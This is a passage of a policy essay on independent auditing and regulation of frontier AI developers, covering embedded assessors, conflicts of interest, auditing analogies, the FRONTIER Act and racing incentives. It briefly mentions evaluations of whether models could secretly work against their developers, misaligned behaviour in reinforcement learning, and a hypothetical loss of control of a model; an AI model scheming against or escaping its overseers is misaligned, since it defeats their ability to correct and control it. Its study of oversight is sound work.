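|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second, broader assessment of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
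| Goodfire | What happens inside models, so that staff can monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI influences who takes part and what they examine. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company can in many cases approve each team member. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

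The agreement with Apollo gives employees clearer rules than they had in October, but the rules are strict. OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would most discourage an employee who wanted to report something that managers were hiding. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

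Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standard yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These are reasonable points about a pilot programme, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request.

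Apollo's publication terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Goodfire's position is the least independent. It will help OpenAI debug training, so it could assess models it helped fix. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is some evidence of independence, but it had a lot to gain from pleasing OpenAI.

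### Money and staff

Outside assessors disagree about whether to accept money from the companies they evaluate. OpenAI offers all of its assessors payment that doesn't depend on the result, but some decline it. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that the field should follow larger, established industries, in which evaluators receive fair pay. Apart from these fees, Apollo refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps employees with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the company that pays for an evaluation still decides whether to pay for another.

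METR relies on donations, mainly from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which a company could withdraw.

METR is tiny compared with the companies it checks. Its first large grant, in 2024, was about $17 million, and OpenAI reportedly considered paying almost 300 times that for Goodfire. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. The six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number, and putting six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36.

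More money alone would not solve this quickly. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). AI companies want people with the same skills and can pay them far more. An evaluator who hopes to work for one of those companies later may also hesitate to embarrass it.

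The security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he still prefers six people to none. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice.

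### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they check no longer choose or pay them. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own.

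The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed the rules for the rest:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

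Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as legal. Average emissions were also about 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system. This reduction was modest, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

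Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from the incentives, not just from choosing more honest auditors. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor earns $2 million a year from a company and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report makes losing the contract 30 percentage points more likely, honesty has an expected cost of 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. Random assignment removes that cost because the auditor's next job no longer depends on the report, and repeat checks add a cost for dishonesty. An evaluator that refuses payment has a similar incentive problem, but it risks losing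 access instead of money.

This reasoning applies to AI companies, but other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again to check the auditor's figure, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is safe. The closest substitute is probably to plant a flaw in a model and see whether the auditors find it, as Anthropic has done in experiments. That would test the auditors' skill, but they might work harder or report more frankly if they suspected a test.

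Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same fairly standard job. Only a handful of organisations can investigate a frontier model, and they have different specialities. Random assignment makes little sense if only one of them knows how to do a particular audit.

### Accounting after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it objected to the accounts.

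Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It limited the partner in charge of an audit to five years in that role, and it made auditors wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. A committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, must now hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from mandatory fees on listed companies.

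These rules reduced several kinds of influence, but the company still pays its auditor. In 2023, the oversight board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed had too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the share for all audits is probably lower.

AI companies could copy the ban on consulting soon, since it requires little more than a definition of consulting. Goodfire's present work would probably no longer count as an independent assessment, though Goodfire could still do it if it were called something else. Having independent directors hire the auditor would also fit the White House accord, which already requires a board committee to receive the auditors' reports. Replacing the people in charge of an audit every five years would be too slow for AI, but replacing them every few months would waste much of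 what they had learned.

AI auditing has nothing like accounting rules, so auditors also have to rely more on their own judgment, which a company can dispute more easily than a clear breach of a rule.

### Four remedies compared

Each of the main remedies deals with a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled assessment fund | Payment by the company under audit | Companies can still limit access, and may together press for a smaller budget |
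| Assignment by a third party | Choosing the auditor, and rewarding a mild report with more work | Companies can still limit access and edit reports |
| Government examiners | Choosing, paying, limiting access and editing, if the law is strong enough | Examiners may want jobs in the industry, and politicians may interfere |
| Protection for staff | Limiting access by frightening employees | Companies can still choose, pay and edit |

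A pooled fund would collect money from all the leading developers and pay the auditors itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that nobody has worked out who should pay. If each auditor cost $500,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, teams of 30 at each of six companies would cost $90 million a year, less than 2% of what OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire. Contributions would have to be compulsory or, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for a testing body, fixed for several years.

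The fund would help much less if companies still chose their own auditors. A third party could assign auditors at random from those with the right skills, and companies could object only if they stated a specific conflict of interest. A second team could then repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up would accredit auditors, but if the companies controlled it, they would still influence who could audit them.

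If a third party assigned auditors, it would also send them from one company to its rivals, which the companies say they fear. The fund could pay auditors for a waiting period between assignments, but there are so few qualified people that every month of waiting would leave some company unchecked.

Government examiners could have the strongest powers. An American bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which records they see. But regulators normally keep their reports on individual banks confidential, so the public might learn less from AI examiners than it has from METR. Examiners can also act too slowly. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

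Protecting staff would take little effort and would make any of the other arrangements work better. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. It does not list private auditors among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee in Korbak's position could not rely on it when talking to METR.

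The Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals with disputes like the one at OpenAI by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company. An employee who reports fraud and then loses their job must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A similar rule for conversations with accredited AI auditors would still let a company dismiss someone who had leaked its secrets, provided it produced the evidence.

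## How the rules could be made binding

An auditor can report that a company has broken the rules, but someone else has to make it stop. A standard becomes a real obligation under four conditions:

- A law or contract requires the company to follow it.
- Someone has enough access to notice a breach and a reason to report it.
- The penalty costs the company more than it gains from the breach.
- Someone can stop a model's release when a penalty afterwards would come too late.

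The less likely a company is to get caught, the larger a fine must be to outweigh what the company gains from a breach. The fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. In a hypothetical case, a company skips some required tests to release a model a month early, which is worth $200 million, and has a 50% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $400 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits also deter companies, but most American AI laws set fines hundreds of times smaller than $400 million.

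### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements begin on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents.

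Both laws require companies to disclose how they use outside assessors, but neither requires companies to hire any. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start a year later. The firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

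| Law | Outside assessment | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies disclose how they use it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies disclose how they use it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's act | Annual audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Outside evaluators under the code of practice, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

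The state attorney general enforces each of the American laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the fines under the Illinois law. None of the three states requires developers to get its approval before releasing a model.

There has been little public enforcement so far, partly because only California's law is in effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. When a law holds a company to rules it wrote itself, vague wording makes a breach harder to prove.

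### The European Union

The EU AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the code of practice is only one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show this in some other way. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for formal European standards.

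The European Commission has much stronger powers than the American states. It can demand documents and source code, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. With an even chance of detection, the expected fine would be $750 million, well above the $200 million gain in the example.

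The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, and they have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The law gives the Commission strong powers to penalise developers and stop a release, but it is too early to know whether the Commission will use these powers or notice the breaches that would justify using them.

### The FRONTIER Act

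The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would group developers into tiers by size, and each tier would have its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
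| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

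Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes his co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill's compute thresholds would limit regulation to a "handful of companies". The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A dangerous model could therefore fall outside the law if better methods let a developer build it with less compute.

The annual audit would check whether a company follows its own framework. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to write weak ones than they do under state law.

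The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the company and recommended sufficient fixes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law.

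Verifiers might also compete to be lenient, because each developer would still choose its own. The FRONTIER Act has two partial remedies. The under secretary could order another assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, much as engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

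### What counts as acceptable risk

Verifiers would have to judge whether a company's safeguards make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without human oversight, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

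Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is actually 5%, the expected loss is $500 billion and it fails. Verifiers have no reliable way to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened. A model with the same 1% risk but only $50 billion in benefits would fail, so the test allows more danger from a more valuable product. This test is much less strict than the 2023 open letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

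The bill doesn't specify how to value a life, or whether a company's profits count as benefits. Verifiers who answered these questions differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one whose answers it preferred.

### One year at a very large developer

The calendar below follows an imaginary company after all the duties have taken effect. The bill sets the intervals, and the starting dates are invented.

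| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 January | The company renews its registration, pays a fee and sends the under secretary its quarterly summary of internal risks |
| 1 February | The verifier sends the company and the under secretary its six-monthly assessment, with recommended fixes |
| 15 February | Deadline for the company to tell the verifier what it will do about them |
| 22 February | Deadline for the verifier to say whether that is enough |
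| 3 March | Deadline for the company to report to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the assessment |
| 1 April | The company releases a new model and a report on its risks |
| 1 June | The auditor delivers the annual compliance report, and the company has until 1 July to publish a redacted copy |
| 1 August | The second six-monthly assessment arrives, with the same deadlines |
| 10 September | Staff discover that they have lost control of a model, and have 72 hours to report it |
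| 21 September | The verifier, which decided on 14 September that its August assessment no longer holds, sends a supplementary report |
| 12 October | Deadline for the company to send the under secretary its response and the verifier's opinion of it |

The company needs nobody's permission to release the model in April. If the verifier had found the safeguards inadequate in February, the company would have had to respond in writing, but the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require it to make the recommended fixes. The Act penalizes violations such as refusing access, failing to submit a report or lying in one. Its effect would depend heavily on the under secretary's regulations, which could specify when fixes are mandatory. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix inadequate safeguards early.

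A company that broke its reporting or audit duties would face a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A company just large enough to count as a very large developer would take in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would be more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be less than 1%. Courts could also order a company to comply, which would probably worry a rich company more than the fine.

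### Emergency orders

Only the secretary of commerce could stop a model, by suspending its development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. The company could also challenge a final order in federal court. Until a final order was issued, it could challenge the provisional one there only on constitutional grounds.

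An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't get around it by renaming the model. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

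The bill does not make clear how close a disaster would have to be before the secretary could act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition covers a present risk of a disaster that is still years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. The power would then cover a model that was already attacking hospitals, but perhaps not one that could help a terrorist next year.

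### What would happen to state laws

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although "new" could mean that existing laws survive. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas. The bill contains no whistleblower protections of its own. The sponsors' June draft had included some, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors later split it into separate bills.

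The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, while the provision in H.R. 9925 has no end date. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

The technology industry wants one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act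 deals with a few closely related ones. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the group's head, says inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That argument is weak against these state laws because their main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information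 Center, a civil liberties group, says that neither the president nor the commission has this power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Federal pressure can help block state AI laws even without legal force. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on AI safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

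On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. This would answer Carson's objection, but courts or officials would have to decide which law is stronger. A state might require more frequent audits, for example, but give its auditors less access.

### Where the bills stand

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text was not public by the end of November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in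 early January will have to start again.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. None of the three panellists in Keith's report was confident that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

The Democrat Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing itself. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, extendable once by another 30. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer believes private testers lack the capacity and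 security clearances to replace the government.

Gottheimer's bill would do more than the FRONTIER Act to stop a release, because the company would have to wait for the NSA's review. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through. The review would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not loss of control or accidents during internal use.

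Senators have made less progress. On 16 September, the Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions (Anews, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). At the end of the month, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by then (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

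### Testing without a published standard

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers submit models for government testing but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or permits, according to MeriTalk. It therefore places no formal duty on companies.

The tests arguably became a kind of licensing anyway. The White House has not published the criteria, and in the same month a government directive led Anthropic to disable two models. Competitors who saw this have good reason to wait for officials to approve their next model, but they cannot know what the officials require. A formal licence would at least come with written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

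The lack of a published standard is a fault, and it makes favouritism hard to detect. But a company can legally release a model that the government hasn't tested. To show that the tests work as a licence, critics would need examples of companies that held back a model because officials disapproved. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is not an example, because the company gave its own alignment results as the reason.

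The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of informal pressure. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as export control.

### Liability, insurance and purchasing

Lawsuits can punish carelessness without a new regulator. Victims have a strong reason to look for a breach, and a court can make a company hand over its internal documents. Damages also grow with the harm, unlike a fixed fine. But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused it. Courts can order a company to stop selling a product, as Florida's attorney general has asked a court to do with ChatGPT, but this is rarely quick.

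Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm.

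Mandatory insurance could make companies pay for some of this risk in advance. If insurers charged less for well-audited models, developers would have a reason to welcome auditors, and a company that couldn't get insurance would be barred from operating. American nuclear plants are insured in roughly this way. Each carries about $500 million of private insurance, and the industry shares the cost of a larger accident up to a legal cap of about $16 billion. The public bears the risk of costs above that.

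Insurers set prices from past losses, but AI has not yet caused the kind of disaster that matters most here. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance seems more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data, than for catastrophes.

Governments can also refuse to buy from companies that don't meet a standard. The contract makes compliance a legal duty, and a supplier that knowingly lies to the US government about its compliance can owe three times the government's losses. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set terms for their own purchases. Gottheimer has proposed a different kind of purchasing rule, which would keep Chinese open models off federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

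A purchasing rule binds only companies that want the contract, and it can't stop them from selling to anyone else. The buyer can also press for fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Whether compliance should block lawsuits

Some people propose protecting companies from lawsuits if they meet a standard. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a licensed private body had certified their models. Supporters argue that this gives companies a strong reason to accept audits, and that specialists can judge a model better than a jury can. They can also argue that it would be unfair to punish a company for a danger that its official examiners missed.

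The main objection is that a company with such protection has little reason to do more than the standard requires. This matters a great deal for AI, because standards can go out of date in months and a company often learns about a new danger before anyone else. Companies would also gain much more from a lenient auditor if they had this protection. Amodei opposes it too.

American courts have considered in other industries whether following common practice or government rules protects a company from liability. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry them, but the court held that common practice was no excuse if the whole industry had been careless. Following a safety law normally counts as evidence of care but does not settle the case. In 2008 the Supreme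 Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device after a detailed review blocked many lawsuits under state law. A year later it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label that regulators had approved, partly because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning itself.

The drug case is probably the better guide for AI. Developers keep changing their models and learning about new faults after release, so they can usually add a safeguard without waiting for a regulator. Letting a jury treat a good audit as evidence of care would still reward companies for having one.

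The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers broad immunity but gives developers none. People could sue a verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit could hardly risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But a verifier that was merely careless would face few consequences beyond losing its licence.

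## Whether rival companies and countries would follow the same rules

An American law could bind every company that sells AI in the United States. Until Congress passes one, a company that slows down has to trust its rivals to do the same. Even then, the law could not make a Chinese company slow down in China.

### The fear of holding back alone

Consider two companies that each decide whether to hold back or race. In this table of invented payoffs, A's comes first and B's second.

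| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, companies A and B each get a payoff of 4 if both hold back, but a company that holds back alone gets nothing. A company that races gets 3 if the other holds back and 2 if both race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. A does better by holding back only if p is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

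Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. AI companies are more often compared to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best outcome is to race while the other does not. If racing alone were worth 5 here instead of 3, A would race whatever it expected B to do.

Inspections can change the payoffs in both games. If inspectors catch a cheater early, the other company can start racing again before it falls far behind. Racing alone might then be worth only 2, and holding back alone might be worth 1.5. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that B will too.

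*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to states. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 2, and defeat or disaster is worth 0, with a 20% chance that a race ends in disaster. If a state could cheat unnoticed for long enough to have a 90% chance of winning when disaster is avoided, cheating would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, more than keeping the agreement. If fast detection cut its chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.8. But if winning were worth 3, cheating would be worth 1.2 even with fast detection, which is still more than keeping the agreement.

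### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or pause. Four parameters determine what they do:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
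- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control** is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** is how unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take.

Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a state that races wins and at zero if a state that pauses wins. They chose the 15% figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

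The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", they could settle on both pausing or both racing, as in the first table above. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when the harm from losing control, C, is at least W(1 − e^−B)q/(1 − s) − 1. If its rival races, the state will pause only when C is at least sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1, which is usually much higher. Here W is the winner's advantage, q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. B is (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty, and measures the advantage gained by racing against a paused rival.

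The next table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with an uncertainty of 0.1. Each cell gives the cost of losing control at which that outcome occurs.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

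A greater fear of losing control eventually moves any pair of rivals towards a pause, and so does a smaller prize. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal rivals are sure to pause once the harm from losing control passes 5.9, instead of 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would win the race. A wide gap makes the leader more willing to pause but gives the state behind more reason to race.

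In The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha argues that Amodei's September plan would create Subversion, because the United States would slow down while export controls on chips kept China behind. He points out that in the model, a laggard stops because it fears catastrophe more, not because it has fewer chips. This is consistent with the formulas, but they also show that chip controls could lower the laggard's chance of winning. In the bottom row of the table, a laggard that races against a paused leader has a 38% chance of winning. Doubling the gap cuts this to 8%, though the laggard still races.

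Politicians who describe AI as winner-takes-all make restraint look less rational. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Dung also worked on the race model, so the two papers are not fully independent.

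The model leaves out pacing, which Roussel and colleagues expect to be rational only under quite specific conditions. They also expect that adding more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. They assume that a pause removes all risk, which favours pausing. They conclude that competition still dominates but that a pause may be closer to countries' self-interest than people think. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order on AI safety that Trump has since revoked.

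### What competitors may agree on

American companies that wanted to limit AI development together would also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat agreements to limit output as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models could look like one of these.

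The risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies agree to do:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
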